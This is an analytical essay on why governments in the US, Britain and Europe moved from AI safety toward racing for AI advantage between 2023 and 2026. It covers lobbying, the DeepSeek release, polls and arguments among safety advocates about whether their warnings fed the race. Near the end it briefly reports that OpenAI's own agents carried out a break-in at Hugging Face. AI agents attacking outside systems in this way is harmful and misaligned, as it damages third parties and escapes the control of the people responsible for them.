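Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day in office, which he could do without Congress. Scientists' warnings were much the same in the weeks before and after the inauguration. Policy therefore changed that day because there was a new president, not because of the warnings.

A change in the party in power could alter policy even if no politician changed their mind. In 2023 a technology industry coalition used an AI model to sort the topics raised at 28 congressional hearings on AI. According to Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness, while Democrats more often brought up discrimination, misinformation and jobs. The coalition represents an industry that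 Congress was considering regulating, but the pattern fits what the two parties later did in office.

Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about how to address AI's risks than about whether AI was risky. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT. Asked to choose, 73% said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern (70% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats), while the rest said the risks would be fairly easy to address. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans also thought it much more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies. The response rate was only about 2%, so the sample probably overrepresents legislators who already cared about AI.

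The same study followed the debates over four state laws. Idaho's legislature voted unanimously to make the software that assesses defendants before trial transparent, but only after the bill's supporters dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. In Colorado, a law about racial discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Biden's order covered both weapons tests and civil rights, and Trump's officials kept only the weapons tests, as these state debates would lead us to expect.

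The election can't explain what happened earlier or elsewhere. Before it, France had opposed rules for general-purpose models and renamed its summit, and Britain had commissioned its growth plan. Chamber of Progress found that lawmakers in Washington had moved during 2023 from talking about a new federal agency for AI to discussing narrower rules for particular industries. Enthusiasm for AI wasn't limited to Republicans either. Heonuk Ha's study of congressional bills on AI found Democrats more active and more positive than Republicans in promoting the technology, according to Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025).

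### DeepSeek's release

A rival's success can make leaders fear for their own position even without warnings about extinction. On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American models at solving hard problems. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance lead of American systems over Chinese ones fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

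The release of DeepSeek's R1 model could not have caused Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, because Republicans had promised the repeal months earlier and Trump signed it on the day the model came out. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defending the decision afterwards by saying R1 showed that "President Trump was right to rescind the Biden EO".

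DeepSeek's effect on later policy is easier to see. CAISI's first public evaluation of Chinese models, that September, covered DeepSeek's. The House of Representatives also held a hearing on the company, where a member criticising the administration's approach said that the United States now had "a real competitor" in AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript House Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). The member complained that the administration might lose to China, so both sides shared the goal of beating China.

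Fear of Chinese competition in AI predated DeepSeek, which made it more urgent. Akin's *House Energy & Commerce Hearing on Technology Competition with China* (2023) records a hearing in February 2023, a month before the open letter that called for a pause. Gus Bilirakis, a Republican subcommittee chair, raised China's investments in AI and wanted Congress to pass laws to help American innovation. That July, another committee held a hearing on "ensuring U.S. leadership" in critical technologies (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commanding Heights* (2023)).

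The release also didn't settle how to respond to it. Anthropic and Sacks both wanted an American advantage, but Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the chips China could buy. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own chips.

DeepSeek's release of R1 explains less of the change in Europe. The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan a week before R1 came out, and France had been preparing its summit since the previous year.

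### Slow growth in Britain and Europe

Most European economies, including Britain's, had grown slowly since the financial crisis of 2008. Slow growth makes it hard for a government to pay for hospitals and pensions without raising taxes, so a technology that might make every worker more productive is very attractive. Labour had promised growth, and for that reason it commissioned its AI plan within weeks of taking office.

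However, growth was also weak in 2023, when Sunak focused on a safety summit. Since the problem barely changed between 2023 and 2025, it can't explain the change of policy on its own. Something that did change, such as the government or the commercial success of large models, must also have contributed. Slow growth also doesn't explain the American change of policy, because the American economy was doing considerably better.

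European governments also had security reasons. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026), a study of Europe's attempts to rely less on American software, quotes the European Commission's statement in its 2025 white paper on defence that geopolitical rivalries had "provoked a global technology race". The European Union also put €120 million into a project to develop computing hardware in the name of European sovereignty. British ministers said that the Sovereign AI unit would "enhance UK national security". A country could grow just as fast on foreign chips and models, so fear of depending on others must account for some of this spending.

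### What the companies asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get approval before a release would be disastrous. The second hearing was called "Winning the AI Race", and Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who announced it, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation".

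Altman's 2025 testimony came more than three months after Trump's first orders on AI, so it did not cause them. He may have been adjusting to a new government that had no interest in licences. He had also used the argument about China long before he asked for licences. Transformer relays a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

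Other companies made the same case. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which supplies data and software to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". When the White House asked for ideas for its action plan, OpenAI used the rivalry with China to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules, in a document that mentioned China more than 30 times. Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in 2025 before the plan came out, and OpenAI increased its spending by 44% from the year before, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people rights* (2025).

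The plan included several things OpenAI had wanted, such as faster building and wider government use. But Trump had his own reasons to agree, so it is unclear how much the lobbying mattered. The companies may also have gained some influence through the White House's hiring of people from the industry. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and another White House adviser on AI came from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had paid for a campaign against California's safety bill in 2024. Officials with that background might have written much the same plan without receiving any submissions.

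The companies did not all want the same policy. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed the submissions through close reading and software that finds patterns in language. It concluded that companies broadly supported American leadership and light regulation but were "far from monolithic". Nvidia, which sells chips, called export controls misguided, while Anthropic asked for stricter ones. Anyone who attributes chip policy to lobbying therefore has to explain why one company prevailed over the other.

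If lobbying explains the change, there must also be a reason why lobbying for light rules did so much better in 2025 than in 2023, when the heads of several leading companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The obvious reason is the 2024 election, which gave the companies a more receptive audience. But in 2026 the same administration restricted Anthropic's models against the company's wishes, so companies didn't always get what they wanted, even from officials friendly to the industry.

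Lobbyists can also use a real rivalry for unrelated purposes. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, who said that competition with China was real but that people used the idea of a race "to unlock" other policies, such as overriding state laws. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who warned in 2018 about talk of an AI race, goes further. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his view that American-linked actors created almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence.

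Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for much of the safety advocacy, so the publication has some interest in stressing the companies' part. But the article discloses this and names the funder among those who shaped Biden's policy. Its evidence about China is useful in any case. China's main recent plan for applying AI across its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, although the government has wanted to lead the world in AI since 2017.

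Two well-known American proposals of 2024 did concern AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay "Situational Awareness" that the free world's survival depended on reaching AGI before China. In November, a commission advising Congress on China proposed a national project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner had also worked on controlling such systems, so his essay belongs partly with the warnings.

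### Deregulation in the name of security

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes how a government can drop safety rules and claim to be protecting the nation. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that every month gained improves national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight could. They conclude that a state should postpone the rules until it has a secure lead.

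That plan makes sense only if the lead lasts, if rules would slow companies down substantially, and if winning makes a country safer overall. Abiri disputes all three conditions. He has good evidence against the first, because the gap between American and Chinese models has been small. In later American and British tests, leading Chinese models were also only months behind. A few months could still matter to a country at war, or to a bank repairing its software before criminals get the same tools, but nobody could build a lasting order on so short a lead.

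His evidence about the cost of rules is weaker. He cites a pilot of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, in which 67% of participants said it streamlined their work, but the framework is voluntary. He also cites a study in which financial start-ups that took part in a regulatory sandbox raised 15% more money, but a sandbox lets firms try out products under supervision, often with looser rules than usual. Neither result shows what a compulsory safety test would cost OpenAI.

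Abiri also argues that deregulation creates the threats it is supposed to prevent. In the near term, it leaves countries open to cyber attacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, models could guide small groups through designing and spreading a pathogen. In the long term, countries afraid of coming second might release systems they can't control. These are largely the dangers that safety advocates had described, and Abiri uses them to argue for regulation on national-security grounds.

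He sees a milder form of the same reasoning in China. In July 2023 Beijing removed a general licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI, while keeping its controls on political content. He admits the evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials debate such things in private.

Most of Abiri's explanation does not depend on the risk warnings. He dates the competitive talk to 2022 and thinks it lasts because companies like freedom and politicians like simple stories. But one of his examples links the talk directly to a warning. In July 2023, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI would pose "extraordinarily grave threats" to American security within two or three years. Abiri reports that Amodei also said a pause would hand power to adversaries. If a senator concluded from this that the country had to move faster, the warning would have had the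 effect described in the stimulus reading. Amodei also ran a company that needed to keep building models, so his warning was hard to separate from lobbying.

### What researchers have measured

Several studies of official language describe the change but do not identify its cause. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Most witnesses came from the technology industry, and participants dismissed some other approaches to governing AI as unworkable or even anti-American. The hearings took place before Trump returned to office, so the study can show how people argued against regulation early on, but not why policy changed in 2025.

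*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes how the language of AI executives and political leaders shifted from safety towards action after ChatGPT. It attributes the shift to technological, commercial and political forces, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares policy documents from several places and says it is unclear how the ideas in them reach policymakers. It suggests interviewing the people involved, and that would be more useful here than further word counts.

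Experiments can isolate a cause because researchers randomly assign who gets which message. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some offices received a story, some expert information, and the rest only a description of the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the email stressed technological competition or ethics. They counted how many offices clicked a link, signed up for an online seminar, or attended it.

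Stories raised legislators' engagement with the researchers' emails by 34%, and expert information raised it by 28%. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, according to The Living Library. Competition and ethics attracted legislators equally well, so talk of a race had no special appeal. But the researchers sent the emails before ChatGPT existed and did not test a message about extinction, and clicking did not commit a legislator to any action.

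GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a survey report published in 2019, describes an earlier experiment in which Americans read different messages about an arms race and then gave their views on military investment and on cooperation with China. Most messages had little effect. One made people more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible, and it reduced agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by 27%. On this evidence, a message about an arms race can make people less keen to join one. The public might react differently from a defence minister, though, because they don't expect to be blamed if a rival wins.

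Polls also don't suggest that American voters pushed their leaders into a race. In a June 2024 poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions that would stop any country from building a very powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted to build one as fast as possible to beat China. TIME reported these results and noted that the group behind the poll campaigns for caution. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) also found that, in April 2026, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

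Many Americans value AI leadership when they aren't asked to give anything up for it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. A politician could therefore have cited polls to support either policy.

None of these studies isolates the effect of risk warnings on governments. To do that, researchers would need to give some officials a warning about extinction and others a different briefing, and compare how much each group wanted to race for AI advantage. They could adapt Schiff and Schiff's method for state legislators, but a president's advisers are unlikely to take part in such an experiment.

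### How much one piece of evidence should count

Without such an experiment, we have to judge from documents and events. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating one's confidence when new evidence arrives, shows why some of them matter much more than others. Suppose that either stimulus or displacement, but not both, explains why a government became more ambitious. Call them S and D, and call the new evidence E. Then:

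odds of S against D after E = odds before E × P(E | S) / P(E | D)

P(E | S) is the chance of seeing the evidence if stimulus is true, and P(E | D) is the chance if displacement is true. Each calculation in the table starts from even odds. The percentages in the second and third columns are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Chance if stimulus is true | Chance if displacement is true | Ratio | Probability of stimulus afterwards |
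|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety institute changes its name | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| An official record cites extinction as a reason to race | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |
| No such record after a brief search | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 45% |
| No such record after a thorough search | 20% | 99% | 0.20 | 17% |

A government that wants to race because of the warnings might well remove "safety" from an institute's name, but so might one that has simply lost interest in safety. One renaming therefore raises the probability of the first explanation only from 50% to 55%. A second would raise it to 59% if the two were independent, but the American institute changed its name less than four months after the British one and under some of the same pressures, so its renaming should count for less.

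The record would matter far more because displacement gives us little reason to expect it. An example would be a private note from 2023 in which an adviser tells a minister that AI could kill everyone and that the country must therefore build it first. A minister who only wanted growth would not need that argument, though he might use it to persuade a nervous colleague. If that happened in 10% of cases instead of 1%, the ratio would fall to 2 and the probability to 67%. The best record would be private and written before the decision by someone who had not previously wanted to race.

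No such record has turned up so far. This is only weak evidence against stimulus, because most private advice from 2023 is still not public and none of these studies set out to find such a record. The search so far is closer to the brief search in the table than to the thorough one.

Some public statements come close to linking warnings about AI risk with the pursuit of advantage. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects remarks by American policymakers about existential risk, including one who said "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". But the policymakers wanted to agree on definitions and to study and prepare for the danger. *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a hearing that covered both the race with China and the loss of control over superintelligence. It quotes a summary by Peter Wildeford, who treats these as separate problems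 and says that any nation could lose control. That possibility gives a government reason to slow down as well as to worry about China.

Biden's 2024 memorandum and Jay Clayton's remarks in October 2026 come closer to the imagined note. They are still weaker evidence than that note would be, because both men used AI's dangers as another argument for a lead that their governments were already seeking.

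Transformer makes the most direct claim, reporting that after ChatGPT, important members of Biden's administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first lasting dominance. The officials' private remarks it cites, which come from Axios, were about beating China. Someone can believe that AGI would bring lasting dominance and also think that AI is perfectly safe, so even a memo stating the first belief would not show that fear of extinction started the race.

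## The argument among AI safety advocates about courting governments

Before 2023, AI safety advocates could only guess what would happen if governments took their warnings seriously, but since then they have had real events to argue about. Some now believe their own side helped start a race, while others think they spoke to too few people. Much of the argument has taken place in essays and on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where people have worried about AI catastrophe for many years. Many participants are judging their own past work, and some earn a living from the kind of work they recommend.

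### One warning, two lessons

*How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful*, a 2023 forum post, supported a pause in AI development but questioned whether to campaign for one. When the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom first described the dangers of powerful AI, many readers concluded that nobody should build it. A few concluded that they should build it themselves, which started the race between companies. The post's author expected governments to split in the same way, with a few trying to build powerful AI themselves.

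This is an argument against campaigning only if three things are true. The campaign has to reach officials who would otherwise have paid less attention to AI, some of those officials have to be more impressed by AI's power than by its danger, and that group has to do more harm than the cautious officials do good. The author thought the third condition quite possible, since most governments had more power to make matters worse than better. The author put the odds that pause campaigning did more good than harm at about even, but thought the earlier warnings had probably been worth giving because they also created the field of alignment research.

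Several replies disputed the claim about attention. The founder of PauseAI, a campaign group, said that the public had already learned of AI's power from ChatGPT and OpenAI's statements. He cited polls in which more than 70% of people wanted to slow AI down, and said that politicians would not act unless somebody pushed them hard. The author replied that attention is a matter of degree, and that busy governments could still give AI less of it.

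Other readers doubted that government enthusiasm would do much damage. One pointed out that governments had not tried to train leading models for military use, probably because they could not keep up with private companies. Another thought a government that joined the race might even slow it by dividing up scarce engineers and chips. Both assumed that a state would compete with the companies, but a state can also help them. The US government has done so by speeding up permits for data centres and keeping chips from the companies' foreign rivals.

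One reader proposed changing the message to present superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as more like an engineered pandemic virus than a nuclear weapon. Governments want nuclear weapons because they deter attack, but such a virus is useless for almost everything except indiscriminate killing, so officials who saw superintelligence that way would have little reason to want it. This is sound in principle, but officials see AI writing software and reading medical scans every day, so they are unlikely to believe that a better version would have no use.

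After the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order, advocates also disagreed about how much credit they deserved. Some thought that most of the recent victories would not have happened without them. Others pointed out that China and the European Union had begun regulating AI before many people there worried about extinction, and argued that advocates should therefore concentrate on making rules precise. This disagreement also affects how much blame advocates deserve for the AI race, because governments that would have regulated AI without them might also have raced without them.

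### The Manhattan Project proposal

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its recommendations. The first was that Congress fund an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, quickly turned into an argument about who was to blame.

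One participant, who had spent the day crying, wrote, "We were totally careless and self aggrandizing." This person pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay on beating China to AGI had reached many important readers. Aschenbrenner had learned much from the safety movement, and one of its leading funders had mentored him. Another participant accepted all of this but denied that it made everyone in the movement responsible. This participant argued that few people blame the whole physics profession for the atomic bomb, even though nobody could have built it without the physicists of the 1930s.

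A less forgiving critic said the movement had always told people that superintelligence was close and immensely powerful, so it was "quite a predictable result" that somebody would ignore the danger and try to build it first. Another participant asked, "Should I lie to people?" This person added that many advocates had kept their beliefs to themselves for years, and that their silence had probably not helped, because AI's power becomes obvious once the technology exists.

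They also argued about export controls on chips to China, which many people in AI policy supported. One participant called the controls a declaration of hostility that was enough to start an arms race. Once two economies no longer depend on each other, each side loses less by racing and stands to gain more. Another had thought at the time that the work on controls was harmful, and was dismayed when fellow effective altruists celebrated it as a success. This criticism is more specific than the complaint about warnings, because it concerns a policy that some advocates chose to support, and people can believe AI is dangerous without supporting that policy.

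The commission's reasons only partly support the critics. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, quoted the argument that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. Schmidt and Work made a similar argument in 2021. A forum reader searched the commission's recommendations and found no mention of AI safety, though they discussed the safety of imported medical devices. Perhaps the commissioners heard the advocates and remembered only the part about power, or perhaps they were listening to other people. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by a freelance journalist, took the second view and called the evidence for a Chinese race "threadbare".

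### Landau-Taylor's case against the strategy

Landau-Taylor (2025) made the charge at greater length in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He studies industrial economics and had been questioning leaders of the movement since 2013. He sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, but argues that the advocates' strategy would fail even if they were right about the technology.

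In his account, advocates spread the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful. A decade ago they persuaded software entrepreneurs, who founded companies to build it, and now they are persuading the US government. He claims that for a hundred years the government has responded to every powerful new technology by driving military research and development, so it will do the same with AI. He concludes that regulation would move the research from private companies to the state, which would probably employ the same scientists.

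He gives detailed evidence about the companies. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's research institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Anthropic received $500 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose head was a major donor to effective altruism. From 2015, effective altruists invited AI companies to recruit at their conferences.

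These facts show that advocates helped the companies, but not what would have happened without them. They also don't separate the effect of belief in AI risk from the effect of practical help. A grant or a skilled recruit would have been useful to OpenAI even if nobody there had heard that AI might cause human extinction. Advocates who brief a senator aren't offering the Pentagon the money and staff that the young companies needed, so the comparison between entrepreneurs and governments applies only to the effect of belief.

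The claim about governments has less support. Landau-Taylor gives no examples for his hundred-year rule, although atomic weapons would fit it. He reports that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement whether raising awareness might speed up AI development. Both knew the argument and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the risks. He now thinks the argument's one flaw was that it was "too grandiose", because he and others had imagined a contest with foreign state projects, but American companies ended up racing each other for profit. This admission is awkward because he goes on to predict a state-led race.

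By late 2026 his prediction had come partly true. The US government wanted private companies' models for military use and had a say in who got some of them first. But the companies still did the research, and there was no public sign that the government was moving it into military laboratories.

Landau-Taylor's essay argued that delay is useless because American institutions are getting worse. Some LessWrong readers replied that they wanted time for technical alignment research, which accumulates even while governments decline. Another said that he had misunderstood most policy groups. According to this reader, they were not trying to halt AI, but wanted openness from companies about their work, more safety research, preparation for international agreements, and slower progress in China. This last goal, however, is a form of AI advantage.

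In a third reply, one reader estimated that the world spent $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. If an alarmed government added $10 billion to each, safety spending would grow about a hundredfold and capability spending by 5%. The estimates are rough, and the argument works only if the government cares about both. So far, neither Britain's fund for alignment research nor the budget of CAISI, the American testing office, comes close to $10 billion.

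One reader confirmed that concern about military uses was the main reason advocates had mostly stayed away from governments until two or three years earlier. This supports Landau-Taylor's claim that advocates knew of the danger, and suggests that they had taken it more seriously than the two leaders he questioned in 2013 did.

### Should safety become security?

After Vance's speech in Paris, many advocates thought they should learn to speak to Republicans and perhaps call their subject "AI security". In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht expected this to fail, and he explained why by asking what had made the 2023 briefings succeed.

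In his account, politicians then knew they did not understand AI and urgently wanted somebody to explain it. Safety advocates could explain it, and they included their warnings when they did. His main example is Sunak. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, though less than they believed. The experts also no longer looked neutral, because an aide could look up in one search which side they had taken on California's failed 2024 AI safety bill.

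The events of May and June 2023 fit Leicht's account of Sunak, but one case is not enough to show that ignorance was why he responded to warnings. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, who took office after three years of public argument about AI, also responded to a warning, this one from his own institute, so perhaps politicians still listen to experts they trust.

Leicht objects that congressional staff will notice if advocates adopt a new name but keep the same demands. If an advocate asked for limits on open models in the name of safety and returns a year later as a security expert asking for the same limits, staff will want to know what has changed. Leicht does not consider "security sounds great to Republicans" an answer. He argues that a new name can signal a new agenda, but that advocates first have to decide which old demands to give up. He wonders whether they can keep warning about military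 races while presenting AI as a security issue. He thinks that adding stricter export controls and secure data centres to the old agenda has not improved their reputation.

In a comment on Leicht's essay, one reader defended the change of language from safety to security. This reader wrote that safety concerns the harm we might do to others, while security concerns the harm that might be done to us, and that only security moves states to act in an age of rivalry. Another reader recalled the American scientists who campaigned against nuclear testing in the 1950s. Those scientists had to accept nuclear deterrence to be heard, and their opponents then found equally qualified scientists to disagree with them. People who adopt the language of security may therefore have to accept some of the policies they wanted to question.

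The British and American institutes are a partial test of Leicht's argument, although they were renamed by governments, not advocates. Both governments dropped the word "safety", but only the American one also dropped loss of control from its institute's listed tasks, so the name itself probably had little effect. This fits the argument, though a government that already values the work can rename it and carry on.

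Leicht also thought that safety lacked every usual source of political strength. Voters approved of it in polls but cared more about other things. Republicans associated it with Democrats, who did not campaign on it. Quiet agreements between the parties work best for cheap measures, and safety rules looked expensive. He therefore advised advocates to save their influence and avoid easy victories, such as state laws passed in alliance with opponents of data centres. His judgement is about American politics in 2025 and is based mostly on his own observation.

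### Too little advocacy, or the wrong audience?

In the same year, the director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, blamed the opposite mistake, too little advocacy. In a series of posts on LessWrong, he estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. He thought researchers already understood the main problem well enough: a company gains most of the profit from releasing a model early but pays only part of the cost if the model does harm. He argued that politicians had to change that incentive and that somebody had to persuade them to do it.

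He considered several ways in which persuasion might backfire. He wrote that it was too late to hide AI from the White House when Oprah Winfrey and the pope were discussing it. He also did not expect modest rules to end in state control. President Wilson took over the railways in the First World War, but the government returned them three years later, and the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952. These cases are good evidence that Americans resist nationalisation, but they are a weaker answer to Landau-Taylor, because the Pentagon can pay for military AI without owning the company that makes it.

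Readers argued that advocates' work with the Biden administration had backfired in a different way, because once Biden acted, Republicans opposed policies that had previously been nonpartisan. The director agreed that supporting an executive order with no Republican backing had been careless. He also thought the order had done little for safety, since a company could report that a model was dangerous and release it anyway. One reader disagreed, arguing that a company that has to report bad results has more reason to fix them.

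The speed of Trump's repeal supports the complaint about relying on one party. But the survey of state legislators conducted before ChatGPT found Democrats much more supportive of formal AI regulation than Republicans, so the advocates cannot have created the whole division. The director's optimism about Republicans rested on his own talks in 2025 with congressional staff, who did not seem hostile to reducing catastrophic risk. His estimate of how many staff worked in each area may well be right, but it doesn't show whether more lobbying would have changed any law. He also ran a group that would have benefited from the shift in funding he wanted.

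Whittlestone assumed that governments might remain uninterested. She recommended doing three kinds of work at once: trying to raise political interest, finding policies that reduce AI risks while serving other goals, and preparing proposals for when interest returns. She thought the shared goals had to be genuine, because it would be wrong to slip safety measures into a bill under false pretences. Besides monitoring, she suggested using AI to develop vaccines, which would help economic growth and protect people from pathogens designed with AI. She also wanted governments to prepare for accidents and attacks that would be damaging whatever one thinks about extinction.

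Her approach partly answers Leicht's objection, since a policy that really serves a government's goals doesn't need a new label. But politicians may use the monitoring to promote their own industry, as Lutnick did with CAISI's first report on Chinese models, and her essay does not discuss this risk. She also thought that a startling new ability or a serious failure might revive interest in safety, and both happened in 2026.

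### Futerman's valley

In 2025 the researcher Gideon Futerman proposed a model in which both sides are partly right. He asked how "awake" a government is to advanced AI, and suggested that safety first falls and then rises as it wakes up. Officials who know little may still slow AI down because voters fear for their jobs. Officials who fully understand the danger may negotiate a halt. Officials in between have grasped that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage, but they fear China more than the technology, so they race to build it. Futerman called this middle stage the "valley of doom".

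By his reasoning, whether to alarm a government depends on how safe the world is if it stays half asleep and on the chance of getting it across the valley. He gave no numbers, but the reasoning is easy to write down. Let L, V and H be the chances of avoiding catastrophe when a government's awareness is low, in the valley, and high. If advocates succeed in bringing it all the way across with probability p, and otherwise leave it in the valley, they should try only if

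p × H + (1 − p) × V > L, or p > (L − V) / (H − V).

Suppose the chance of a safe outcome is 60% if the government pays little attention to AI, 30% if it pays attention but pursues advantage, and 90% if it takes the risk seriously. Advocates should then speak out only if they have a better than even chance of persuading the government to take the risk seriously. If the first figure is only 40%, a one in six chance is enough. Two advocates who agree completely about how governments behave can therefore give opposite advice because they disagree about how safe we are now.

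Futerman used the British institute as an example of extinction fears producing a useful policy when a government was only slightly awake. That fits 2023, when Sunak created the institute but did not reorganise the state around superintelligence. But Futerman placed Britain on the curve after seeing what it did. Without an independent measure of awareness, one could equally say that Sunak had crossed the valley.

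Burnham's later response to the institute's warning is a better test. The letter described the danger almost fully. If he still understood the danger only partly, Futerman's argument implies that he should have wanted to race, but he asked for international rules instead. The letter may have helped him understand the danger well enough not to want a race. But Futerman wrote mainly about the US government, and Britain has little hope of a decisive lead over the United States or China, so a partial understanding of the danger may never have tempted Britain to race.

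Futerman admitted that his single scale was a confused concept, because it combines several kinds of knowledge. Whom officials fear may matter more than how much they know. Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, sounds like an official in the valley when he cites AI's dangers as a reason to be first. But the American wish to lead is older than that argument, so the model does not explain where it came from.

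Futerman also predicted that warning shots, meaning accidents or attacks serious enough to change policy, would help only if people saw AI itself as the threat. If people blamed terrorists or China, officials would want better AI for their own side. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites the American response to Sputnik as a precedent. Less than a year after the Soviet launch, Congress was spending heavily on science education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

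The American response to Mythos roughly fits this prediction, because officials worried mainly about hackers and foreign states. The Hugging Face break-in fits less well. OpenAI's own agents carried it out, so nobody could blame China. Several other governments then asked for international checks, but Trump still refused to slow development.

Futerman's advice differed sharply from Leicht's. He wanted advocates to join a broad coalition with people worried about jobs, and to prepare the public in advance to draw the right lesson from an accident. He also wanted them to stress the difference between general technological rivalry with China and a race to superintelligence. In an earlier paper, he and Corin Katzke had argued that building superintelligence would threaten a country's own security, so even a selfish state should avoid it. But he thought this argument was fragile, because officials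 might accept the claim about AI's power and reject the conclusion.

### Looking back in 2026

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long criticised claims that AGI is near, wrote about Anthropic's dispute with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, over military use of its models. He blamed advocates who had described chatbots as the beginning of AGI, arguing that this had given AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. Governments, he wrote, had then become "covetous" of it. He quoted Casey Mock, another critic, who thought that advocates had expected sensible officials and failed to plan for impulsive ones.

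Marcus suggests that warnings about AI spurred a named official, but he says only that hype was "perhaps in part" why Hegseth was so aggressive. He gives no evidence about what Hegseth had read or whom he believed. Company executives had also told Washington that AI would decide the contest with China. Marcus's argument also depends on the models being much less capable than advocates claimed, which is harder to maintain after Mythos.

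In the week that Hugging Face disclosed the attack, before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, the blogger henryaj asked in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* whether correct predictions had made matters worse. The post was mostly about research. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had helped invent a way to train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. They meant it to align AI with human wishes, and it turned text generators into useful assistants. People from the AI safety movement also worked out how predictably models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

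The blogger henryaj admits that others might have made the same discoveries. The essay is still stronger evidence than most of these retrospectives, because it names particular techniques and explains how they helped. But those techniques helped companies build AI, and they don't show that warning governments about AI makes them want it. The essay's conclusion is also an example of how people who regret the race can come to care who wins it. Now that there is a race, henryaj would rather see the United States ahead than China, but would prefer a multilateral slowdown to either.

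Advocates who thought Mythos would help their cause also disagreed about whether it had. *Have we already lost?* (2026) counted the model among the reasons for optimism, arguing that people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than about abstract arguments. The head of CeSIA, the French safety group, was less hopeful in a LessWrong post that summer. He wrote that Mythos had helped him make the case on cyber security in meetings with ministers' staff, but that officials' concern went no further and they often asked whether it was "just hype". In Europe he saw a push for technological sovereignty, with safety an even lower priority.

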